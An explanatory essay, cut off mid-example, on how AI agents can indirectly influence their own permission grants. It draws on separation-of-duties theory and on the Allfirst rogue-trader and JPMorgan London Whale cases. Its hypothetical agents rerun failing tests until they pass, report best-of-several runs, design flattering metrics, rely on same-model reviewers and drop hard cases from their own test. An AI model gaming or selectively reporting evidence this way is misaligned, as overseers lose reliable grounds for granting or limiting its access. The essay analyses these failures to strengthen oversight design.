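# Preventing AI agents from influencing their own permission grants

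## What separation of duties requires, and how an agent can influence its own permissions

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It needs permission to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. An agent receives some permissions when it is installed. Others depend on a later decision, such as when it asks to read a customer database, or when its operator considers letting it change software without a person checking each change. A *permission grant* is any decision that lets an agent or a person do something it could not do before. The *grantor* is whoever makes that decision, which may be a manager, a committee or another program.

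Two old rules of computer security apply to such decisions. Under *least privilege*, a party holds only the permissions its current task requires. Under *separation of duties*, no single party controls every step of a sensitive process, and above all, nobody approves their own request. In the usual example, one clerk enters a payment to a supplier and a different employee releases the money, so a clerk who invents a supplier must fool or bribe a colleague to get the payment released.

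An operator can easily make sure that an AI agent has no way to approve its own access, but separation of duties is hard to apply to what happens before the approval. The person who approves access often knows the agent's work mainly through reports, logs and summaries, which the agent may have written. Whether separation of duties still protects anything in that situation depends on the rule's original purpose.

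### Where the rule comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that security engineers still use, including least privilege and *separation of privilege*, its version of separation of duties. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations. Once different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

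Two keyholders protect against a single deception only if they get their information from different sources. If the same forged letter persuades both of them, the second key adds little besides delay. Saltzer and Schroeder also use the term *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a human can judge whether the access is necessary. Requiring a manager to approve an agent's request is a prescript in this sense, and the approval is only as reliable as the information the manager has.

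David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed bookkeeping in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, as the military wanted, but businesses also needed their records to be correct. Clark and Wilson wrote nine rules for keeping records correct. Thirty-eight specialists met that October to test the rules, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) collected the results in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The participants thought the model was a useful first approximation, but that it was incomplete and not fully consistent.

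One of the nine rules covers the permission list, which states who may run which program on which data. Only a person with the authority to certify the list may change it, and that person may not run the programs it covers. The workshop's summary shortened this to a requirement that only a security officer change authorisations. The working group on auditing wanted to drop the rule as a special case of the requirement that users have authorisation. That seems wrong, because a list that authorises one person both to edit it and to work under it meets the general requirement, and only the specific rule forbids it.

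Clark and Wilson also divided data into *constrained* items, which the system trusts, and *unconstrained* items, such as text a user has just typed in. Unconstrained data becomes trusted only through a certified procedure, which either converts it into a valid constrained item or rejects it. Under this scheme, an agent's report about its own work is unconstrained data, however official it looks. A procedure can check that a figure has the right form and agrees with other figures, but a false figure can pass both checks. For that reason, the workshop group on "reality" pointed to auditors' practice of writing to the other party in a transaction to ask whether it took place as recorded.

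The same group gave the most useful account of what separation should achieve. It wanted functions divided so that people have conflicting motives and can independently confirm the results, and it considered a separation adequate when nobody can start a harmful action alone. In purchasing, for example, separate people submit the requisition, issue the order, receive the goods and authorise payment. In accounting, one worker handles the assets, another keeps the records of those assets and a third authorises. Whoever authorises a payment can therefore look at a delivery record that the requester did not write, and much of the protection comes from that separate record as well as from the split between requester and approver.

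The current official text on separation of duties is AC-5, a control in the SP 800-53 catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It requires organisations to identify and document which duties of individuals need separation, and to define access to match. In its commentary, NIST says that separation of duties "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". *Collusion* here means that parties who are meant to check each other act together instead, with or without an explicit agreement. NIST also says that staff who administer access control should not administer audits. AC-5 refers to "individuals or roles", while the neighbouring control on least privilege, AC-6, explicitly covers processes acting on behalf of users. AC-5 does not specify whether two running copies of one AI model count as two individuals.

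### Direct and indirect self-approval

*Direct self-approval* occurs when a party makes or edits its own permission grant, as when a clerk releases a payment he entered or an agent adds a line to the file that lists its permissions. Software can block this, and some agent systems refuse any action by an agent that would widen its own access.

*Indirect self-approval* occurs when a party does not make the grant but controls what the grantor relies on. Suppose the clerk cannot release payments, but the colleague who can sees only the clerk's note ("goods received, invoice correct") and attached scan of the invoice. Two people took part and the colleague was free to refuse, but any grounds for refusing had to come from what the clerk chose to supply. Members of the 1987 workshop described a similar case, listing among the weakest forms of separation the one where a single person or process gains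 control over two separated duties, "perhaps through indirect paths".

*Grant evidence* is everything the grantor relies on: reports, logs, metrics, explanations and other parties' reviews. *Independent evidence* is the part that the party being judged could not write, select or alter. A warehouse delivery record is independent evidence about the clerk's payment, unlike the clerk's note.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a formal version for networks of agents, represented as points in a graph. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V when U can write to some place that V reads, or when the two can message each other directly, provided that the influence potential reaches a threshold θ. A separate relation, Gates(U, V), holds when U has approval authority over something V could access. Direct self-approval is then Gates(U, U). The indirect kind, which Parisel calls *decision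 manipulation*, occurs when U gates V and a path of arrows leads from V back to U, so that V can influence the agent that approves its access.

In Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent writes to a "review evidence" queue. A deciding agent reads that queue and writes its verdict to another queue, which controls a release the requester wants. Each agent stays within its own permission budget, so reviewing permissions one at a time does not reveal the loop shown in the graph.

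The threshold θ is the weak part of Parisel's method, because influence potential measures how far apart in the organisation the two agents' permissions lie, weighted by sensitivity, and not how much the decision depends on what the requester wrote. In the example it equals θ, at 0.21875, only because the decider can also read a deployment policy in the engineering department. Without that permission, it falls to about 0.055 and the arrow and the warning disappear, although the requester still writes the whole evidence queue. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary access controls. For studying permission grants, it makes more sense to set θ to zero and count every link from a writer to a reader.

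### Where an agent can enter the chain

An agent's actions usually affect its later permissions through a series of steps. The agent acts, something records the action, someone condenses the records into a summary or a score, and the grantor reads that and decides what the agent may do next. The agent can influence the decision at several of these steps.

An agent can influence its own permissions by supplying the data used to decide them. Many records of an agent's work begin as the agent's own output, just as a currency trader at the bank Allfirst supplied the figures behind his own risk limit. NIST has controls for audit records because privileged users who are being audited may switch off logging or change the logs. These controls include storing records on a physically different system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and giving most privileged users read-only access.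 They all protect an entry after someone has made it, so they don't correct one that was false from the start.

An agent can influence its own permissions by designing the metric used to judge its reliability. If it proposes "tasks closed without a complaint", it can report every number truthfully, but tasks with errors that nobody has noticed yet will still count as successes.

An agent can similarly influence its permissions by choosing which results to report. Suppose an agent's work passes a certain check half the time. If the agent may run the check five times and report the best run, and the runs are independent, the grantor will see a pass with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, even though nothing in the report is false.

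A manager with thousands of log lines to review needs a summary, and a language model is the obvious tool for producing it. NIST requires that software for condensing audit records leave the original content and its time order unaltered. A summary that omits every failure still meets that requirement, so the protection works only if someone checks the original records.

An agent can also influence its permissions by explaining why it wants them. If it writes, "I need write access to repair the failed backup," a busy grantor may assume the access allows only that repair, when it could allow much more.

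Finally, an agent can influence the review of its own requests. Operators increasingly use a *reviewer model*, a separate model call that approves or denies another agent's requests. If the agent can start that call, write its instructions or choose which of several verdicts goes forward, it also controls the review. Even a reviewer that the agent cannot influence may be a weak check if it is another *instance* of the same model (a separate running copy with its own context and task), because two copies tend to miss the same things. This *correlated error* can occur even if the copies never communicate.

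### A worked example

Suppose a company uses Agent A to maintain its billing software. Agent A works on a test copy and requests production access, the right to change the live system that charges customers. It runs the tests and writes the test log. Agent B, a second instance of the same model, summarizes the log in one page. A manager reads the summary and grants the access.

```
agent A --> test log --> instance B --> summary --> manager --> production access
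   ^                                                                    |
   +--------------------------------------------------------------------+
```

An arrow from a party to a document means the party writes it, and an arrow from a document to a party means the party reads it. The long arrow at the bottom represents the permission, which goes to A.

A can influence the manager's decisions about its own permissions through the log and B's summary of it, which is Parisel's pattern of decision manipulation. An auditor who checks only that the requester and the approver are different parties would still pass this arrangement, because A requests permissions, the manager approves them, and A cannot edit the permission list. Suppose 12 of 200 tests fail at first, A reruns those 12 until they pass, and the log keeps only the last run of each test. B accurately reports that all 200 tests passed,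 and the manager reads the report correctly but still does not know that 12 tests pass only some of the time.

Most of the obvious repairs leave A's path to the manager open.

| Change to the arrangement | Path from A to the manager |
|---|---|
| The manager reads the log as well as the summary | Open: A wrote the log |
| A human colleague replaces B | Open: the colleague summarises A's log |
| A separate program runs the tests and writes the log, but A wrote the tests | Open: A selected what the log covers |
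| A separate program runs tests that another team wrote, and records every run | Closed for the results, if the log has no room for A's text |

The link between A and the log is therefore the one to replace, because a better summariser further down cannot restore failures that were never recorded. To meet all three parts of the definition of independent evidence, the replacement must prevent A from writing the results, choosing the tests or altering the log afterwards. The condition about A's text in the last row is easy to overlook. A wrote the software under test, so if the log copies messages that the software prints, A can use them to address B directly. A log with fixed fields (test name, time, pass or fail) prevents this. It is an example of Clark and Wilson's certified procedure, which accepts only a narrow kind of input.

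Once the log is independent, B matters less, but it may still do harm by describing 12 failures as minor, with the same optimism A would have shown. For a grant of this size, the manager can read the failure count directly from the test program.

Some of the evidence for a grant will always come from A, because a request has to state its purpose. A reasonable test is whether the evidence would still justify the grant without anything that A wrote, selected or could have altered.

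### Influence without intent

This can happen even if A doesn't want the access or mean to mislead anyone. It may have rerun the 12 tests because engineers commonly do that with unreliable tests, and kept the last result because that is the usual format. An over-optimistic summary can be worded exactly like a dishonest one, and the manager who reads it makes the same grant. Saltzer and Schroeder list accident alongside deception, and Parisel says explicitly that a warning from the graph does not prove malicious intent.

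The right response depends on intent, since a careless agent needs a better procedure and a deceptive one needs to be removed. A deceptive agent will also place its errors where they benefit it. But honest optimism also consistently biases reports in favor of granting access. An operator who keeps widening access for the agents that send the best reports will give the most access to agents that are good at the work, describe it generously, or both, and won't be able to tell which from the reports alone.

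### What current guidance asks

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists least privilege as the first of its ten principles. Its main requirement on escalation is that an agent gain wider access only through explicit authorisation, not by inheriting it from broad permissions set at deployment. Developers should check each tool call before it runs and limit the rate of calls, so that attempts to gain more privileges are detected. Deployers should require fresh authorisation for any action outside the agent's scope. Under a separate principle on auditability, they should also protect logs and make tampering evident. Bengio and colleagues write that official frameworks are converging on least privilege as a baseline,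 though not yet as enforceable regulation.

These measures deal well with direct self-approval. They address indirect self-approval less fully, because the least-privilege principle requires somebody to authorise an escalation but doesn't specify what that person should rely on. Bengio and colleagues recognise the wider problem that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make it hard for human operators to verify the oversight itself.

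NIST, the US standards agency, may provide more detailed rules through its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, which is meant to adapt the catalogue containing AC-5 to single agents and groups of agents. The project's name follows a September 2026 executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. As of October 20, 2026, the project page had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

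## The Allfirst trader who supplied the data behind his own risk limit

In February 2002, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) discovered that John Rusnak, a currency trader at its Baltimore subsidiary, Allfirst, had hidden losses of $691.2 million. Rusnak had no power to set his own limits. Other employees measured his risk, valued his positions and confirmed his trades, but for about five years much of the information they used came from him.

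AIB's board ordered an inquiry led by Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator. His firm, Promontory Financial Group, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz published their findings in *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), better known as the Ludwig report. The investigators interviewed about 55 current and former employees in 30 days. They could not compel anyone to testify, Rusnak refused to speak to them, and they described their conclusions as preliminary.

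Rusnak joined the bank in 1993, promising to profit from small price differences between currency options and currency forwards (contracts to exchange currencies at a set price on a later date). In practice he mostly bet on whether a currency would rise or fall. Around 1997 he contracted to buy a lot of Japanese yen, and the yen fell. He hid the loss and kept trading, hoping to win the money back. The hidden losses reached $89.8 million by the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million by the end of 2001.

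### How a risk limit works as a permission

Allfirst controlled its traders mainly through *value at risk*, or VaR, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in a given period. Its model generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of exchange rates, calculated the profit or loss under each, and used the tenth-worst result as the VaR. If the model is right, the portfolio will lose more than that only about 1% of the time, but VaR doesn't measure how large those losses could be.

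Bank policy capped VaR for all currency trading at $2.5 million and allotted $1.55 million of that to Rusnak. A limit like this is a standing permission grant, because the trader may keep taking positions without individual approval as long as reported VaR stays below it. Rusnak could not change his limit, but he could change the VaR figure that the bank compared with it, which makes this a case of indirect self-approval. He falsified the inputs to the risk model and left the model itself unchanged, unlike the JPMorgan unit that replaced its model in 2012.

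Suppose a trader holds $150 million of yen, and in the tenth-worst simulation the yen loses 2% of its value. VaR is 2% of $150 million, or $3 million, almost twice Rusnak's limit. The trader then adds false entries that seem to cancel part of the position. (For simplicity, each false dollar here cancels a real one. Real options offset a position less neatly.)

| What the bank's records contain | Reported yen position | Reported VaR | Room under a $1.55m limit |
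|---|---|---|---|
| The real purchases | $150m | $3.0m | None |
| The same, plus false options that seem to offset $80m | $70m | $1.4m | $0.15m |
| The same, plus a false late sale of $30m | $40m | $0.8m | $0.75m |

The real VaR is $3 million in every row. In the last row, the trader appears to have used about half the limit and may buy another $37.5 million of yen, which would raise the real VaR to $3.75 million.

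The low VaR also made senior managers less likely to scrutinize the trading. VaR was the only measure of currency-trading risk in the briefing books of Allfirst's asset and liability committee, and Ludwig's investigators listed the small formal limits among the reasons management gave the operation so little attention.

The bank did sometimes catch Rusnak over his limit. In mid-1999 colleagues warned in a memo that this was happening about once every three months. The Irish Times' *Memo on trading risk sent to Rusnak in 1999*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the bank redesigned its risk-monitoring program and installed it on Rusnak's computer too, to "hopefully avoid future over-limit situations". The Irish Times' *Comfortable US family bank image shattered* reported that an Allfirst official verified the memo, but the bank did not take the breaches as a sign that something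 was wrong. The Ludwig report does not mention the memo.

It is reasonable to show a trader his own risk figure, because he needs it to stay under his limit. However, a dishonest trader can use the same program to test false entries until the figure is low enough. Nobody has shown that Rusnak did this, but a year later he cited the need to watch his VaR as a reason to supply the bank's exchange rates himself.

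### False options

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If that price is far above the market price, the right is already valuable, so the buyer pays a large premium for it. Rusnak would record two such options on yen at once, one supposedly sold to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and the other supposedly bought from the same bank. The premiums were identical, so no cash needed to move. The option he "sold" expired the same day, while the one he "bought" lasted about a month.

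If each premium was $10 million, Allfirst's books that evening showed a $10 million asset with no matching liability, which was enough to conceal a $10 million loss. The imaginary right to sell yen also seemed to protect the bank against a fall in the yen, so it reduced VaR. When the option came due, Rusnak replaced it with another.

The pairs made no commercial sense, because a month-long option should cost more than a one-day option, and a real owner would not let a valuable option expire unused. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began, so nobody noticed the pairs.

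The back office, which recorded and settled trades, also had to confirm them with the other party. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. By September 1998 he had mostly stopped, apparently because he had persuaded the responsible employee that pairs of trades with no net payment didn't need confirming. Confirming them would also have meant calling Asia in the middle of the night. The employee said that senior staff had agreed to the exception at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators found nobody to corroborate this, and the practice had begun well before then.

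Questioning Rusnak was also unpleasant. He berated back-office staff and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have some of them fired. The staff believed managers would side with traders, who made money for the bank. In Ways & Means' *Flimflams, Scams, and Ripoffs* (2017), a podcast from Duke University, Rusnak described the status that came with the job: "People don't often question you." A vice president in operations suggested telling the internal auditors about the trouble with confirmations, but nobody told them.

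The auditors also had chances to find the false trades. In 1999 they tested none of Rusnak's trades for proper confirmation. In August 2000 they tested 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options then on the books were false. The investigators calculated that testing two options would have given the auditors roughly a 75% chance of finding a false one, and testing five would have raised that to more than 95%.

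### False late trades

Allfirst's middle office, which measured risk, calculated VaR on a spreadsheet that took some of its figures from Rusnak's personal computer. These included "holdovers", trades he had supposedly made after a cut-off late in the day. He invented the holdovers and didn't enter them in the trading system, but they made his open position look smaller.

Finance staff from AIB later examined 58 days within a three-month period and found holdovers on 52 of them. Rusnak sometimes left the same one in place for three days in a row. Anyone who had checked the next day's trades for a holdover would have seen that it wasn't there.

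The employee responsible for checking VaR independently was the only person working full time on measuring risk in the currency portfolio. She was very inexperienced and had little supervision. She ran the calculation herself but used Rusnak's figures, so only the arithmetic was independent. Internal auditors and risk-control staff knew that he often reported holdovers, but they didn't make the comparison either.

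### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

Rusnak also falsified the rates that the bank used to value his positions, mostly by altering the "forward points", the difference between today's exchange rate and the rate for later delivery. This helped him appear to stay within a separate limit, a *stop-loss* that capped his losses at $200,000 a month. Small changes were enough, because moving a rate by 0.2% on a $150 million position changes the reported result by $300,000.

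Allfirst's policy required the back office to get rates for its monthly valuations from a source independent of the traders. A federal regulator raised the issue around 1995, and internal auditors cited the department for it in 1998. Managers replied that they had fixed the problem, and an audit in 2000 confirmed that the monthly rates were independent.

In 2000 a risk-control analyst planned to replace manual checks of the daily rates with a direct download from Reuters, the market data service. Rusnak insisted that he needed the rates to monitor his VaR and suggested a feed from one of his own files. The analyst built a system that downloaded the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his hard disk, then passed them to the front, middle and back offices.

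In July 2000 an analyst from Allfirst's separate risk-assessment department learned of the arrangement and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." When she asked why the back office didn't get the rates itself, the risk-control analyst told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed. She did not alert senior management at that point. In spring 2001, she and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, took their values from somewhere other than Reuters.

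Her department lowered its rating for control of market risk from "Good" to "Weak", which lowered the more prominent overall rating only to "Acceptable". The back office began using a separate download in October 2001, but nobody checked whether Rusnak had changed any prices before then. The internal auditors were reassured that his rates matched an independent source when the new system came in, but he seems to have stopped altering them in April, around the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet. AIB's own trading experts found the earlier manipulation only after the fraud was discovered.

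### Separate roles without independent evidence

Allfirst had formally separated the duties. Rusnak traded in the front office, the middle office measured his risk, and the back office confirmed and settled his trades.

Allfirst's faults went beyond its data, because in practice the separation was far from complete. All three offices reported to the same treasurer, David Cronin, who was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz called this reporting structure "inconsistent with maintaining an appropriate separation of duties". Rusnak also checked and settled the brokers' bills himself, which someone else should have done.

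But the data seem to have mattered more than the reporting lines. A middle office that reported directly to the chief executive would have calculated the same false VaR from the same spreadsheet. The back office that exposed Rusnak still reported to Cronin, and it succeeded once its staff contacted the banks on the other side of the trades. A separate reporting line would mainly have helped them do this sooner, by making it easier to stand up to him.

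Other inquiries failed because the people under question were the ones who answered them. In May 2001 a market source told AIB that Allfirst was trading very heavily. AIB's chief executive asked Cronin, who replied that turnover averaged $159 million a day, and AIB accepted the answer. Reports that Cronin began receiving the next month showed turnover of nearly $4 billion on some days. In January 2002, AIB queried open currency positions of more than $100 million in year-end figures. A finance officer apparently took the question to Rusnak, who said the positions had been misreported.

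National Australia Bank, which had five risk-management committees at the time, lost A$360 million in a similar way in late 2003. The Treasurer (2004), a magazine for corporate treasurers, described how the bank's currency traders entered false trades or rates at about 8 a.m. They had learned that the operations staff began checking at 9, which left them an hour to change or reverse the entries.

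### The checks that worked, or would have

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. The employee said that such trades offset each other and didn't need confirmations. The supervisor disagreed and, by his own account, ordered him to confirm them and all similar trades. On January 30 he found two more unconfirmed tickets, and a search turned up 12 trades in all. That night the employee called the Asian banks, which either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

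Rusnak produced 12 written confirmations by Friday morning. He had made them on his computer, with counterfeit bank logos, and kept them in a file labelled "fake docs". The back-office staff thought they looked wrong and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak promised to supply the broker's number, which would have let him choose who answered. He never supplied it, and on Monday he did not come to work.

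Other simple checks could have exposed him years earlier. Comparing his daily profit and loss with the bank's general ledger would have revealed wild swings and frequent breaches of his stop-loss. A list of valuable options that expired unused would have included one option from every false pair. Under a US guideline, bank traders are also supposed to stop trading for two weeks a year, so that a colleague has to take over their positions. Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on holiday.

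The decisive check in Rusnak's case took one clerk a night on the telephone, which suggests he was wrong to argue in Ways & Means that no scheme of protection could work unless auditors were smarter than traders. He was, however, good at adapting to new measurements. When managers told him in 2001 to use less of the bank's balance sheet, he raised $300 million by selling real options and entered false trades to make it look as if he had bought them back. Late that year Cronin ordered him to get the balance below $150 million by year-end. He did, and in mid-January it jumped to well over $200 million in a single day. Another measure built on Rusnak's entries would probably have failed too, but he couldn't control the answers to the clerk's calls to Asia.

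The Ludwig report therefore recommended that risk-control staff check prices directly with a market source, and that the bank generate its own confirmations for every trade. AIB dismissed six more people, including the head of the back office, Allfirst's head of internal audit, and Cronin, and gave the group's head of internal audit a direct line to the board's audit committee (AIB, 2002). Cronin later consented, without admitting the allegations, to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order of prohibition against David Cronin* (2006), which concerned his supervision of Rusnak.

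### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

Rusnak meant to deceive. He pleaded guilty to bank fraud in October 2002 and received a sentence of seven and a half years. Lawrence Journal-World's *Ex-trader pleads guilty to fraud* reports that prosecutors said he did not profit directly from the losses, but that the false profits earned him bonuses of more than $650,000, of which he collected about $433,000. In The Irish Times' 2014 interview *Clean living*, he said he hid the first loss out of ego and a belief that he could make the money back. An AI agent can mislead a grantor without any such motive. The case provides little evidence about how often an agent would do so, with or without intent, or whether it would adapt, as Rusnak did, when someone blocked one way of doing it.

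Rusnak also had a career at stake, and much of his influence came from that. He could shout at a clerk or threaten to resign. On the last Friday, his supervisor, Robert Ray, warned the back office that losing Rusnak's profits would lead to job losses there. An agent has no job to resign from, but the people who rely on its output may defend it much as Ray defended Rusnak. The prospect of prison might deter another trader, but it has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

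The two-week holiday rule also relies on the replacement being a different person, who would be puzzled by options that expire unused. If the replacement is another instance of the same model, it might not flag them as odd.

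## The JPMorgan unit that replaced the measure of its own risk

At Allfirst, Rusnak falsified the inputs to the bank's risk model but left the model itself alone. Ten years later, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase exceeded its risk limit, then switched to a new risk model built by one of its own employees, and its reported risk fell by half. The unit made the change openly, and the bank's reviewers approved it. The unit's positions later lost about $6.2 billion.

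Most of what is known about the model comes from two inquiries. A task force of the bank's own managers reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's work an "inside job" because it endorsed conclusions the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already reached about himself. That is a fair reason to distrust the report on Dimon's responsibility, but it matters less for the model, since the task force itself supplied many of the most embarrassing details.

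### A portfolio that was supposed to shrink

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio was meant to protect the bank against losses on its loans when borrowers defaulted.

By the end of 2011, senior managers expected fewer defaults and wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) reports that the CIO's managers planned to reduce the capital requirement gradually. Instead of simply cutting positions, they added new ones that would bring in income and gain value if credit conditions improved. According to the Senate investigators, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three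 months of 2012. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

### January 2012

Like Allfirst, JPMorgan set limits on VaR, both for the CIO and for the whole bank, but it defined VaR as the loss it expected to exceed on 5 trading days in 100 instead of 1 in 100. From January 16 to 19, the CIO's positions pushed the bank over its $125 million limit. The unit also exceeded its own limit for four days in a row (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*).

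According to an internal notice about the breach, the CIO had developed an "improved" model that would probably end it. The CIO expected to have the model in use by the end of the month. Based on the figures for January 18, it would cut the unit's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. On January 23, Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank, until January 31.

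The quantitative analyst in the CIO who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and the task force found that he had asked for more support than he received. He reported to a trader responsible for the portfolio. On the day of the temporary increase, that trader emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the task force's report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

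The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on Monday, January 30. The CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million the previous Friday to $66 million under the new model, without a matching reduction in the traders' positions.

The bank used the new model for about three months. In April it told investors that the CIO's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. Staff from the central risk department took over the portfolio on April 30, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). In early May the bank found errors in the new model and went back to the old one. Under the old model, the first-quarter average was $129 million.

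### Dividing by the sum

The CIO's model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets. Somebody had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand, and one of the formulas was wrong. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) notes that spreadsheet errors are common, since people mistype data and a spreadsheet picks up new mistakes as it passes between users.

The formula calculated how much certain market rates had changed from one day to the next, including the default rates implied by market prices. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. With invented numbers, the difference looks like this:

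| Move in the rate | Change | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | +10 | 10 ÷ 100 = +10% | 10 ÷ 200 = +5% |
| 105 to 95 | −10 | −10 ÷ 100 = −10% | −10 ÷ 200 = −5% |
| 95 to 85 | −10 | −10 ÷ 90 = −11.1% | −10 ÷ 180 = −5.6% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every change and therefore halves the measured *volatility*, the typical size of the changes.

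Suppose a portfolio gains or loses $5 million for every 1% move in the rate, and the standard deviation of the daily moves is 10%, or $50 million. If the moves follow a bell curve, the loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days, so VaR is about $82 million. The faulty formula halves the standard deviation to 5%, which reduces VaR to about $41 million. A trader who is about $22 million over a $60 million limit would therefore appear to be about $19 million under it.

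The task force thought the real error had probably halved the measured volatility. But the error may not have caused the entire fall from $132 million to $66 million. The new model also differed from the old one in design, and the CIO's portfolio responded to market moves in a more complicated way than this one does, so the two halvings may match partly by chance.

### Designing the measure and falsifying the data

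Rusnak's false options could be checked by asking the Asian banks whether they had traded with him. Nobody outside JPMorgan could have said what the CIO's true VaR was, because every VaR figure depends on which past period is used and how complicated contracts are represented. Competent people make those choices differently. A unit that helps to make them can lower its reported risk without entering a false number, and may sincerely believe the lower figure is better.

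This is still indirect self-approval. The CIO could not raise its own limit, but it could propose a different way of measuring risk, and under the new measure its existing positions fit within the limit.

*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* treats the loss as the result of an authorised position, whereas most large trading losses came from fraud or unauthorised trading. That is right about the position and the model, but the traders' valuations of their positions came under suspicion. JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results because it no longer trusted those valuations, and in 2013 US prosecutors charged two former employees with using them to hide losses. The prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017. The accusations did not involve the formula in the VaR spreadsheet.

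### What the reviewers checked

The Model Review Group was separate from the traders and could have rejected the method. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous analysis, argues that the group considered whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it. The task force's findings support a stronger criticism, that the group did not test the method itself rigorously.

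The reviewers required only limited back-testing, which means comparing a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed. They also didn't compare the new model's results with the old model's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. That assumed what they were supposed to find out. A comparison would have obliged somebody to explain, position by position, why the new model showed half as much risk, though it would not have proved the new model wrong.

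The reviewers noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error. They approved the model with a plan for the CIO to automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. Staff kept changing formulas and code after the approval, so the version in use could differ from the one reviewed. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the CIO, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws.

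The approver was independent, but most of the evidence for the grant came from the CIO, which designed the model, supplied the results for review and ran the calculation afterwards. A reviewer reading the description of the method would probably have missed the wrong divisor, because the method was sound and the spreadsheet didn't follow it. To find the mistake, someone outside the unit would have had to test the spreadsheet on inputs with known answers, or rebuild the calculation from the description and compare the results.

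The CIO also had risk limits based on measures it had not replaced. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits from January to April 2012. These independent warnings achieved little because managers could let a breach continue, and a measure constrains a trader only if somebody has to act on it.

### The case for the new model

The CIO had respectable reasons for wanting a new model. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk of a portfolio in which some positions offset others, and new international capital rules called for better models. Work on the new model had begun in 2011, and the CIO had submitted it for review that November, so it was not created in January to escape the breach.

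The unit also knew its portfolio better than anyone else in the bank, and an outsider might have produced a worse estimate by missing how two contracts offset each other. Banks often change their models, too. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* quotes a news report that by April 2013 JPMorgan was using at least its fourth VaR model for these positions since January 2012. The bank said that the latest change brought the portfolio into line with similar products and had an insignificant effect on average VaR for the affected businesses.

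All of this is a good reason to let the CIO propose a model and explain its portfolio to whoever tests it, but a poor reason to rely on the CIO's version of the calculation. If the old model was too conservative, running both models for a few months would have helped show that, because losses would have exceeded the old VaR on far fewer than 5 days in 100. The bank could evidently run the old model, since it used that model to recalculate the first quarter.

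The divisor may well have been an honest mistake, and the task force treated it as one. But when a group designs the measure applied to it, honest mistakes in its favour are more likely to go uncorrected. If the formula had doubled the CIO's VaR, it would have made an embarrassing breach much worse, and the analyst's managers would have wanted it checked that week. Halving the VaR gave them the result they expected.

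### When an agent writes its own test

An operator may have good reason to ask an agent to write the test for its own work, since the agent may know the task in more detail than anyone else. AI developers already use models to help build tests for those same models. The JPMorgan case suggests letting the agent propose a test while someone else decides whether it replaces the existing one.

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and its operator will let it work without review once its error rate is below 5%. Under the current test, it makes 14 errors in 200 cases, or 7%. The agent proposes leaving out 60 cases where the customer's request was ambiguous, because no answer to them is clearly right. Ten of the 14 errors were in those cases. Without them, the agent has 4 errors in 140 cases, or 2.9%, and it qualifies.

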